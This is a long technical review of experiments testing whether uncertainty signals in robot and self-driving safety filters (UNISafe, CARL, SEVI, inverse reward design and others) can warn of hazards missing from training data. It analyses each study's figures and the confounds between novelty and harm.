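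$$\text{regret} \approx T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{number of questions} \approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

With one input dimension and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of about 0.01, and the robot asks a question on about 10% of steps. With ten dimensions, the regret is about 0.52 and the robot asks on 72% of steps. Halving that regret would take about two million times as many steps. These are rough figures for an upper bound, so a real system might do better, but a camera image has far more than ten dimensions.

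Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can also earn high rewards in a world where its actions have lasting effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, with an algorithm for Markov decision processes that have infinitely many states and irreversible actions. The agent's total regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent never gets a reset, but it still needs a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar states.

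In the catastrophe model, the agent never observes a payoff, so the payoff function has no effect on the algorithm's behaviour, as Plaut and colleagues point out. For a given mentor policy, the robot would ask about the same inputs whether the mat or the acid was dangerous. If both are far from anything the mentor has advised on, it asks about both. It learns from the mentor's answers which one to avoid, and it can then cross similar mats without asking again.

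The similarity measure has to preserve the relevant differences. Plaut and colleagues suggest that any out-of-distribution detector could supply the distance. But if the detector's features make acid look like water, the distance between the two is close to zero. Local generalization would then fail in that feature space, because "drive on" is good advice for water but terrible advice for acid.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. The formal mentor chooses an action from the same input as the robot, so if the weakened panel and sound floor produce identical input, the mentor recommends driving over both. The robot follows this advice and falls through, with no regret relative to the mentor. An engineer who knows about the corrosion could prevent the accident, but nothing in the input would prompt the robot to ask for help.

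## Experiments in which the hazard is kept out of training

The most direct test of an uncertainty alarm is to leave a hazard out of the training data, include it in the test and check whether uncertainty rises. Few studies have done this, and the best-known ones measured the uncertainty of something other than a cost critic.

### UNISafe: uncertainty counted as failure

In the closest study, Seo and colleagues introduced the safety filter UNISafe. The filter relies on a world model, a set of networks that predict what the robot's actions will lead to. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state $z'$ from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier trained on labelled recordings outputs a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure.

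The filter's critic learns from the world model's predictions, so it needs no further driving. Without discounting, its safety value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

This value is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe. If it is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. A cost critic instead adds up costs over time.

The world model can make absurd predictions where data are missing. In one example, a simulated car drives into a failure region that the recordings don't cover, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A critic that learns from this prediction will treat the region as safe. UNISafe therefore adds an ensemble of networks that also predict the next latent state, and measures their disagreement $u$ with the Jensen-Rényi divergence. It then replaces the margin with

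$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. When $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$ the margin is negative, so the critic learns to treat the step as a failure. It also learns to avoid states from which the robot can't escape such a step.

UNISafe measures the uncertainty of an ensemble that predicts motion, not the uncertainty of the critic. Its designers wrote the rule that links uncertainty to harm.

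### A car that stays in a safe strip

In the first test, a simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can steer left, right or straight ahead. Any position more than 0.6 metres from the centre line counts as a failure. None of the 1,000 training trajectories enters this region, so the classifier has no failures to learn from and any alarm must come from uncertainty.

Seo and colleagues knew the simulator's equations, so they could calculate which states are truly unsafe. Many of these are inside the strip. A car pointing straight at the edge needs 0.8 metres to turn parallel to it, even at the maximum turning rate of 1.25 radians per second, so a car any closer than that cannot avoid crossing the edge.

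A looser threshold raises the published true-positive rate and lowers the true-negative rate, so "safe" is the positive class in the published rates. The table converts them to make "unsafe" the positive class. The last column gives the share of test drives that stayed safe under each filter's learned policy.

| What the alarm measures | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
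|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence (UNISafe) | 95% | 7% | 0.94 | 97% |
| "Total uncertainty" | 97% | 11% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Largest predicted noise (aleatoric) | 88% | 22% | 0.83 | 79% |
| Density of state and action | 88% | 2% | 0.93 | 77% |
| Density of state alone | 56% | 1% | 0.78 | 64% |

The density-based detectors estimate how common an input is in the training data. The one that uses only the state missed 44% of unsafe states, probably because the world model's bad predictions often land on familiar states, like the car that jumped to safety. The step looks strange, but the state it leads to doesn't. (An appendix to the paper describes this detector as frequently rejecting safe states, which contradicts the paper's own figures.)

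UNISafe's lead over "total uncertainty" is small, and the comparison has no error bars. The name "total uncertainty" is also misleading, because each ensemble member in that version predicts only a mean, with a fixed noise level, so the variance across members already measures disagreement. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether separating disagreement from noise helps, especially since the car task has little randomness. The clearest result is that predicted noise alone is a poor warning signal.

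### The hazard fills the gap in the data

A balanced accuracy of 0.94 is good for a novelty detector, but it can't show that uncertainty responds to harm, because the unsafe states are almost exactly the ones missing from the data. No recorded car enters the failure region. A car in a doomed state inside the strip would go on to fail, so the recordings can't include those states either, except perhaps just before a recording stops.

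Seo and colleagues could have declared the outer region harmless without changing any training images. The ensemble's uncertainties would have been the same, so the filter would still have kept the car in the strip, even though leaving it would have been harmless.

A rough calculation shows how much the score depends on this. The published rates imply that about 53% of the tested states were unsafe. If the region on one side of the strip had been harmless and the recordings had been the same, half of those unsafe states would have been safe. The same alarm would then have had a false-alarm rate of about 39% and a balanced accuracy of about 0.78.

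The second car test provides more direct evidence. The hazard is a round obstacle in the middle of a square area. Driving out of the square is safe, but the recordings don't cover the area outside it, and the world model is highly uncertain there. UNISafe would have penalized a car that avoided the obstacle by leaving the square. To prevent this, Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the square. This correction was sensible, but it required knowing in advance that the unfamiliar area was harmless.

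They also varied how much the training data revealed about the obstacle. Each dataset had 1,000 careful trajectories, which never hit it, and a number of random ones, which sometimes did.

| Random trajectories | Unsafe share of data | Balanced accuracy, known failures only | Balanced accuracy, with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
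| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no failures in the data, the filter without uncertainty was no better than chance. Adding uncertainty did not improve the filter when there were 500 or more random trajectories. So uncertainty was a useful substitute for missing data about the obstacle, but this experiment again compares a hazard with the familiar area around it.

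### Falling blocks

In the next test, a simulated robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues trained most filters on 3,000 recordings that included both successes and failures. They trained one filter on 1,500 successes only, so the hazard, a falling block, was missing from its training data. They then ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

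| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe (known failures and uncertainty) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with "total uncertainty" | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| COMBO, a conservative critic | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

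The filter trained only on successes is the most relevant one. Without a single dropped block in its data, it reduced failures from 41% to 28%, about as much as the filter that had learned from failures. (With 1,000 runs each, the difference between 28% and 30% could easily be chance.)

However, this protection weakened when the task or the task policy changed. Seo and colleagues also tested a harder version of the task, with varied block sizes, weights and friction, and a second task policy, which had learned by imitating 200 safe trajectories. In the three additional combinations of task version and policy, the successes-only filter reduced failures by only five or six percentage points. UNISafe, whose training data included failures, still reduced them by 27 to 30 points.

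None of these runs compares harmful departures from the training data with harmless ones. With a stack of blocks, an unfamiliar movement probably has a good chance of knocking something over, so a detector that responds only to novelty could do well. The unfinished runs suggest that UNISafe sometimes blocked harmless actions too, though some of those runs might otherwise have failed. COMBO overrode 55% of actions and failed as often as the unfiltered robot, so overriding many actions doesn't guarantee safety.

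In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga, removing a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data contained 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with the filter that used only known failures.

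This is a large effect on a real robot. But both filters had learned from collapses, so the hazard was in their training data, even though many of the ways to cause it were not. Every replayed sequence was also harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would stop a harmless one.

A few demonstrations with altered scenes are more informative about harmless novelty. When the target block had a new colour, uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter worked normally. When the images differed much more from the training data, even the fallback action was too uncertain, and the robot halted. UNISafe can also flag a tower with a different arrangement of blocks as out-of-distribution. There is no sign that these larger changes made the tower more dangerous, so the alarms seem to have depended on how well the model handled the new images. Seo and colleagues didn't report how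 often such alarms occurred.

The UNISafe paper states that the method assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions or unknown disturbances appear while it works. For a delivery robot, a new mat could be a visual distraction, and a slippery floor could be an unknown disturbance. The world model's predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations, in which case low uncertainty is misleading.

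### A hazard in familiar territory

Cao and Bansal (2026) study this last problem in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The obstacle the car had to avoid was familiar, and only the slipperiness was new.

UNISafe's uncertainty stayed low across all positions and headings, and the car hit the obstacle. All the ensemble members had learned the same speed from the same recordings, so they made the same wrong prediction. If the camera image doesn't show the slippery zone, their input also contained nothing new, which makes the zone much like the weakened floor panel.

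Cao and Bansal also tested ACoFi, a filter that uses the gap between the critic's estimate and its training target. It too failed to prevent the collision. The estimate and the target both depend on the same faulty world model, so they can agree even when both are wrong. The gap doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, but ACoFi's failure is a reason not to rely on a critic's internal consistency.

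The paper's own method compares the world model's latest prediction with the latent state inferred from the next image. If the car has gone further than predicted, the filter evaluates a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest safety value among them. In the slippery zone, this made the car steer away in time. A wider range triggers the fallback only if it includes a state that the critic rates as dangerous, so the filter may not respond to an unexpected slip far from any obstacle.

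This method works only if an error appears before the harm. A slippery floor can produce such an error, but a panel that collapses as soon as the robot touches it can't.

A hazard can also look familiar if the encoder discards the features that distinguish it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, and then the filter has to treat them alike. UNISafe trains its encoder partly on failure labels, which should help it keep features relevant to known hazards, but a hazard missing from the data has no such labels.

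*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses UNISafe's uncertainty term for a more modest purpose, to stop a safety policy from exploiting the world model's errors. An uncertainty term that indicates where data are missing is enough for this.

### Lava that the designer forgot

A robot can also predict the result of an action correctly without knowing whether that result is bad. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied this problem with a robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer chooses the reward with only these terrains in mind, so the reward doesn't penalize lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the first lava it encounters.

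Their solution treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote for each terrain feature, and $w$ a candidate for the weights she intended. The probability of her writing $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average total of each feature along the robot's path in training when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the intended weights.

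If lava has its own feature, that feature is zero on every training path. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior, as it did for the acid weight in the three-weight critic.

The robot then samples several reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward. Suppose the sampled weights for lava are −3, 0 and 2. If the robot takes the worst case separately at each step, it gives lava a weight of −3. It would also give −3 to an unfamiliar but harmless carpet with the same prior.

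Finding the worst case also requires a reference point, because only differences between rewards affect behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average features from training worked best. This choice also favours the familiar, because a very uncertain robot tends to behave as it did in training.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In a more realistic version, it received 50 noisy numbers for each grid cell, none of which was a lava indicator, and the designer fitted the reward to 1,000 samples of the known terrains. In both versions, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported these results in bar charts, without exact rates.

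The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it could classify a lava cell as a target.

These tests have the same confound as UNISafe's first car test, because lava was the only new terrain and it was always harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the method as creating "generic incentives to avoid unseen or novel states". They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid something good, such as a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the resulting policy as choosing actions whose possible rewards have low variance. Variance is high for anything whose value is unknown, whether it is good or harmful.

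The uncertainty in this method is about what the designer wants, so it is closer to uncertainty about cost than UNISafe's is. But it applies to the weights of a linear reward function, and the robot uses a planner to find its path instead of learning long-term costs.

### Pedestrians who don't give way

The nearest thing to a cost critic in these experiments is a collision predictor for a self-driving vehicle. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, trained five networks to predict the probability that a short manoeuvre ends in a collision. The networks learned from whether recorded episodes ended in a collision, not from their own later predictions as a cost critic does. At each step, the vehicle runs every network 20 times with dropout, which gives 100 predictions $P$ for each of 11 possible manoeuvres. It then picks the manoeuvre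 with the lowest value of

$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + 25\,\mathbb{E}(P) + 2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. These weights make uncertainty very expensive. If half the predictions are 0 and half are 1, the first two terms add up to 62.5, whereas a certain collision costs only 25. Such a complete split is an extreme case, but the vehicle would then prefer the certain collision if the travel times were equal.

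In training, the simulated pedestrians cooperated with the vehicle to avoid collisions. Lütjens and colleagues first tested the system with corrupted observations of such pedestrians. Its uncertainty, summed over the manoeuvres, rose in every case:

| Observations | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Added noise | 0.82 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 |
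| Position hidden | 2.41 |

The vehicle had fewer collisions than an otherwise identical one without the uncertainty penalty in three of these four conditions, and about the same number when observations were dropped. The signal was therefore useful, but the source of harm was still the same kind of pedestrian as in training. Only the observations were new, and a novelty detector would also respond to those.

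Lütjens and colleagues then tested the system on pedestrians who don't cooperate, the kind of danger that motivated their work, but uncertainty "did not significantly increase". They suggest that these pedestrians may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative ones also walk in straight lines when they are far away. Their other explanation is that dropout tends to be overconfident.

If the first explanation is right, this result favours the novelty hypothesis, because the behaviour became more dangerous without the input becoming less familiar. The evidence is weak, though, since Lütjens and colleagues don't report how much the uncertainty changed or how many collisions these pedestrians caused.

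A simpler experiment in the same paper gives some support to the harm hypothesis. The networks were trained only with obstacles on the vehicle's right, then tested with one on its left. Uncertainty rose mainly for the more dangerous actions, those heading towards the obstacle, and stayed lower for headings away from it, although the obstacle's position was new in both cases.

But the obstacle was a known hazard in a new place, like the crate in the corridor. We should also expect this pattern mathematically, because when all the networks agree that a heading is safe, their predicted collision probabilities are all close to zero and can't vary much. A harmless object on the left, such as a shadow, would have made a better comparison.

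### The missing test for cost critics

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept a whole type of hazard out of a cost critic's training and then measured the critic's uncertainty near that hazard. Recent work on critics usually changes the conditions instead. Shithil and Liu trained SEVI's evidential critic on demonstrations of failures, then tested it under shifted conditions. Ju and colleagues also tested familiar hazards in new conditions, as did Kwon and colleagues. None of the three studies describes leaving out a type of failure.

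## Experiments with familiar hazards in unfamiliar conditions

Many tests of uncertainty place a hazard the system has already learned about in a new setting, as with the delivery robot's crate in a corridor. These experiments can show whether uncertainty improves on predicted risk, but not whether it detects a new kind of hazard.

### Lava in new levels

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) studied whether agents avoid a danger they know when its location changes. Its simplest worlds are grids of 25 cells with one goal and one lava cell. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, entering the lava earns −1, and either ends the episode. Agents trained on 1,000 such grids still entered the lava in some new ones.

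The researchers then trained nine networks separately and averaged their estimates of future reward, which made these accidents less common. In one grid, one network's estimates alone would have led the agent into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move. The agent used only the average, so this result doesn't show that disagreement among the networks is useful.

A harder test used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents' decisions did little to prevent falls into the lava. An agent in mid-air can't avoid the lava below, so the fatal mistake comes several steps before the harm. The researchers suspect that this delay made the danger harder to learn than in the grids.

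They next checked whether the five agents' estimates of future reward could at least warn of a fall. Their warning score combines the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these estimates:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much the mean and the standard deviation count. Low expected reward suggests danger, so a sensible $\alpha$ is negative. The coin is worth 5 and falling into lava −5. If, for example, all five networks estimate a reward of 2, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is zero. If three estimate 5 and two estimate −2.5, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is about 4.1. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$, the scores are −2 and about 2.1, so the alarm can distinguish two situations with the same mean.

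Kenton and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on only 10 levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less with predicting falls within ten steps, and even less for agents trained on 25 levels. This may be because the mean becomes more reliable with more training levels, so the standard deviation adds less.

The improvement is largest one step before a fall, when a warning is least useful because the agent is usually already in the air and cannot recover without outside help.

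Every step in this test comes from a new level, so the comparison is fairer than one between a new hazard and familiar conditions. But the steps just before a fall may still be less familiar than the rest, since agents rarely fall in training levels they have mastered. The networks also estimate reward, not cost. Their estimates might differ because of uncertainty about the lava or about whether the agent will reach the coin, and the standard deviation can't be used to distinguish the two.

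### A car wider than any in training

A network that predicts catastrophes directly is closer to a cost critic. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a system, CARL (Cautious Adaptation in RL). CARL trains in a range of simulated environments where accidents do no damage, then continues learning in an environment outside that range.

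| Task | Training range | Most extreme test |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a corner in a car | width 0.05–0.10 | width 0.20 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | length 0.4–0.8 | length 2.5 |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | size 0.026–0.027 | size 0.029 |
| Running on two legs | one joint disabled | a different joint disabled |

The kinds of accident stay the same. The car can touch the edge of the road, the pole can fall, the hand can drop a ball, and the running robot can hit its head on the ground.

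CARL has an ensemble of three or five networks. Each predicts the next state and the probability that it is a catastrophe. A planner tries out many action sequences in these networks and picks the one with the highest predicted reward minus $\lambda g(A)$, where

$$g(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\text{number of networks with } c(s_i) > \beta}{K}$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $c(s_i)$ is a network's predicted probability of catastrophe at step $i$, and $K$ is the number of networks. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.5, a plan receives a penalty each time a network predicts a probability above 0.5 at a step. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10{,}000K$, so each penalty subtracts 10,000 points, whereas completing the turn adds 100. One penalty is therefore enough to rule out a plan if another plan has none, so the method behaves much like a rule that uses the highest of several cost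 predictions.

The score counts how many networks predict danger, not how much they disagree. The penalty is highest when all five networks predict a catastrophe, even though they then agree completely, and it is zero when they all give a catastrophe a probability of 0.4. CARL's results therefore can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of predicted risk.

The penalty helped. With the widest car, CARL was the only method that completed the turn. It drove more slowly and took a wider line, while the others hit the edge on nearly every attempt. In the ball task, it dropped the balls less often at every ball size than the same planner without the penalty. With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed nearly every time, but CARL kept the pole up longer.

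Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without catastrophe labels, which judges each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards, a form of conditional value at risk. On the running task, this general pessimism did not make up for the missing labels. The version without labels reached a reward of about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version with labels and nearly 1,200 for the planner with no added caution.

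Like the weakened panel, the extra width is dangerous but absent from the networks' input. That input includes the car's position, speed and steering angle, so at the start of a test it is the same for a narrow car and a wide one, and so is the networks' uncertainty.

For a rough calculation, suppose the car touches the road's edge when its centre is closer to the edge than half its width. At a distance of 0.04, every car wider than 0.08 touches the edge, which is 40% of the training cars. Well-trained networks would all output 0.4 there, so they would not disagree, and more training on the same range of cars would not change this number. At a distance of 0.06, every training car was clear of the edge, so the networks would output zero, although a car of width 0.20 would extend 0.04 past the edge.

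The predicted catastrophe probabilities alone therefore can't explain CARL's success with the widest car. The planner probably left extra room because the networks' predictions of where the car would go were uncertain. CARL also learned from each attempt with the new car, but this can't fully explain its success, because it already did better on its first attempt.

More caution did not always help. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.25, the car often did not turn, because turning could bring it too close to the right-hand boundary. It then sometimes hit other boundaries it had never encountered in training. The networks apparently did not reliably flag these new boundaries as unsafe, since that would have given the planner a strong reason to avoid them. Yet the networks had been trained to predict this kind of accident, in which the car touches a road boundary.

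### Driving in snow and fog

Uncertainty can also come from a network that doesn't predict danger. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, studied networks that steer a simulated car from its camera images. They trained an ensemble of these networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving, each labelled with the steering angle a human driver chose. The variance of the networks' proposed angles measures the ensemble's uncertainty about where to steer. An alarm goes off when the variance exceeds a threshold based on sunny driving.

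The test recordings contain 265 failures, in which the car leaves the track. Some happen in extreme weather or darkness and others in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest happen in sunshine, with steering networks that the researchers deliberately made faulty.

Grewal and colleagues compared their ensembles with two earlier detectors. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which compresses each camera image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training images, so SelfOracle is essentially a novelty detector. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) presented a detector of the same name, which maps the parts of an image that influence the steering network and raises an alarm when the map is unusual. Stocco and colleagues reported that it could predict 98% of failures up to three seconds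 ahead.

The main score in the comparison is $F_3$, which combines the detection rate $R$ with the precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

This score gives much more weight to missed failures than to false alarms. A detector that catches every failure still scores 91% if half its alarms are false. The table shows detection rate and precision, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, with the overall $F_3$ in the last column.

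| Detector | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network, sunny | $F_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% | 90% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% | 66% |

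These results are somewhat optimistic because Grewal and colleagues report each method at its best threshold. Still, the ensembles outperform the other methods by a large margin, and an ensemble of five networks achieves most of that improvement.

In sunny weather, which was familiar, SelfOracle caught only 57% of failures, whereas the ensembles caught more than 90%. So disagreement about steering must contain information that the novelty of the whole image does not. For instance, when a car drifts towards the edge of the track, the scenery may look ordinary while the networks disagree about how to steer back.

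The networks had never learned any costs, so this result does not show that the ensemble was sensitive to harm. It also does not show that networks can detect their own faults. The recordings came from earlier work, and Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles, keeping only those that could drive several sunny laps without error. Competent networks therefore detected a faulty network's mistakes, which is easier than detecting an error that they all share.

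The weather results are harder to interpret because Grewal and colleagues don't separately report how often the alarm went off while the car was driving safely in snow or fog. Weather that the car can drive through safely is like the coloured mat, new but not dangerous. According to their description of the metrics, they counted false alarms on sunny runs, but elsewhere they describe precision as "measured in anomalous conditions", which seems to contradict this.

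In the extreme-weather experiment, the ensemble of 50 detected every failure in the snow and raised no false alarms in the sun. A detector that responds to any bad weather would get the same result.

The timing of the warnings gives some indirect evidence. In extreme weather, the ensemble of 50 detected every failure one, two and three seconds ahead, but an alarm that stayed on for the whole snowstorm would have done the same. In milder weather, it detected all failures one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead. The alarm was therefore not always on, and disagreement within the ensemble seems to have risen as the car approached the edge. That is encouraging, but the false-alarm rate during safe driving in the same weather would be much better evidence.

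A similar problem affects SelfOracle's original evaluation. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, SelfOracle detected 77% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 11%, whereas the earlier method DeepRoad detected 32% with a false-alarm rate of 9%. Warning signs appeared up to six seconds before a failure. But the researchers caution that the simulated conditions on the test tracks worsened smoothly by design. A pure novelty score would therefore rise steadily and appear to predict the failure at the end of the track.

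*Centaur* (2025) measured what happens when a car acts on such alarms. It tested several uncertainty measures on a planner that chooses the car's path, and defined a failure as a driving score of zero. The best measure used entropy over five classes and identified 62.8% of failures. However, switching to a cautious fallback path lowered the average driving score with every measure. The more failures a measure identified, the worse the fallback system scored, because the fallback paths were so conservative. In one failure that *Centaur* illustrates, the planner was confident in its wrong choice, so the system had no uncertainty to act on.

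### A cost critic in altered scenes

SEVI provides the most direct evidence, because its uncertainty comes from a cost critic. Shithil and Liu tested it on three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three or fit a nut onto a peg. In the third, a real robot arm had to insert a USB connector into a socket. Violations included dropping a block or nut, jamming the nut, and pressing too hard on the USB socket.

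The critic learned from examples of failure. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the thresholds for risk and uncertainty. They kept the same definition of a violation in the altered tests, but moved the cameras and the stack of blocks, misaligned the nut and peg, and added unfamiliar objects and cable layouts around the USB socket.

These changes made the input much less familiar to the critic, at least in the USB task. Shithil and Liu measured the distance between the critic's internal features and their usual average, scaled by how much the features normally vary. This distance averaged about 1.2 for ordinary runs and above 8.5 for the altered ones.

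SEVI had the highest balanced accuracy of any critic in all three altered scenes, with 0.80 for the blocks, 0.65 for the nut and 0.74 for the USB connector. An ensemble of five critics scored 0.74, 0.59 and 0.64, and a single critic of the kind used in SQRL scored 0.66, 0.49 and 0.58. The detection and false-alarm rates behind these averages are more informative.

| Critic (detection / false alarms) | Blocks | Nut | USB |
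|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic, no uncertainty | 61% / 29% | 38% / 41% | 51% / 35% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 54% / 16% | 55% / 46% | 40% / 23% |
| Ensemble of five | 63% / 15% | 34% / 15% | 43% / 15% |
| SEVI, risk only | 61% / 28% | 38% / 46% | 54% / 36% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 73% / 12% | 48% / 17% | 57% / 9% |

The ensemble detected about as many unsafe runs as the single critic on the block task, and fewer on the other two. Its higher balanced accuracy came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. That is useful for a robot that has to get work done, but designers want an uncertainty alarm to catch dangers that the ordinary risk estimate misses.

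SEVI's uncertainty improved detection by 12 percentage points for the blocks, 10 for the nut and 3 for the USB connector. It reduced false alarms by a larger margin on every task. Even so, 43% of the unsafe USB runs went undetected.

The drop in false alarms is puzzling because adding uncertainty as a second trigger can't remove any false alarms if the risk threshold stays the same. The most likely explanation is that the two versions used different risk thresholds. If the uncertainty trigger catches some of the dangerous cases, a designer can set a higher risk threshold, which avoids many false alarms. But Shithil and Liu don't give the risk-only version's threshold for this test, so some of the gain may come from a poorly chosen threshold in that version.

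The USB task gives some evidence that the critic does not react to everything new. In ordinary scenes, SEVI detected 82% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 14% of safe ones. In the altered scenes, where even the safe runs contained unfamiliar objects, it detected 57% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 9% of safe ones. If the alarm responded to every kind of novelty, the false-alarm rate should have risen. However, the critic also reacted less to danger, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

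Shithil and Liu also report an AUROC of 0.94 for SEVI's uncertainty estimates in the altered USB scenes, compared with 0.89 for the ensemble and 0.62 for dropout. They don't specify which cases count as positive, so these values could measure how well uncertainty identifies wrong predictions rather than how well it ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones.

### How much uncertainty adds to risk

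Shithil and Liu also compared the triggers while the robot was learning its tasks, without deliberately altering the scenes. The robot's behaviour changed as it learned, so the critic still had to evaluate actions that its training data might not cover. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per training run, summed over the three tasks. The total for uncertainty alone is calculated from the published percentages.

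| Trigger for recovery | Unsafe events | Compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 776 | |
| Uncertainty only | about 695 | −10% |
| Risk only | 626 | −19% |
| Risk or uncertainty | 479 | −38% |

Using both triggers led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. The two signals must therefore detect partly different problems. The improvement over risk alone ranged from 13.9% for the nut task to 53.1% for the USB connector task. The nut task accounts for more than half of all unsafe events, so it strongly influences the overall percentages.

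The uncertainty trigger may also have made the filter intervene more often. A risk-only filter with a lower threshold would also intervene more often and might prevent some of these accidents, but Shithil and Liu don't report that comparison. The robot's success rate on the USB task rose from 66% to 83% with the uncertainty trigger, so it did not become safer merely by doing less.

In a separate USB test with the thresholds kept fixed, the uncertainty trigger reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 during recovery from an unwanted contact and from 33 to 15 during recovery from a stuck connector. Together, these results give good reason to think that uncertainty can add useful information to predicted risk when the critic has already learned about the hazard.

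With an unmodeled hazard, the robot might have to rely on uncertainty alone, since the critic would not have learned to predict a high risk there. The reduction of only 10% from the uncertainty trigger is weak evidence about this case. A critic with plenty of data on a hazard should predict the danger with low uncertainty, so the trigger should seldom go off. Near a new hazard, it might go off more often, or it might go off less often because Shithil and Liu chose its threshold using failures of the kinds that the critic had trained on.

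One experiment with SEVI comes close to testing this. Shithil and Liu trained critics with 20, 100 or 200 recordings of one failure, a USB connector getting stuck between two video ports, and measured their uncertainty on 50 other recordings of it. Uncertainty fell as the number of training recordings grew. The failure was equally harmful in every case, so the difference came from how much data the critics had.

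Even the smallest training set included stuck connectors, and all 50 test recordings ended with the connector stuck. If recordings of stuck connectors were excluded from both training and setting the threshold, getting stuck would be an unmodeled hazard. The experiment would also need an equally unfamiliar but harmless movement for comparison.

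## Tests that separate novelty from harm

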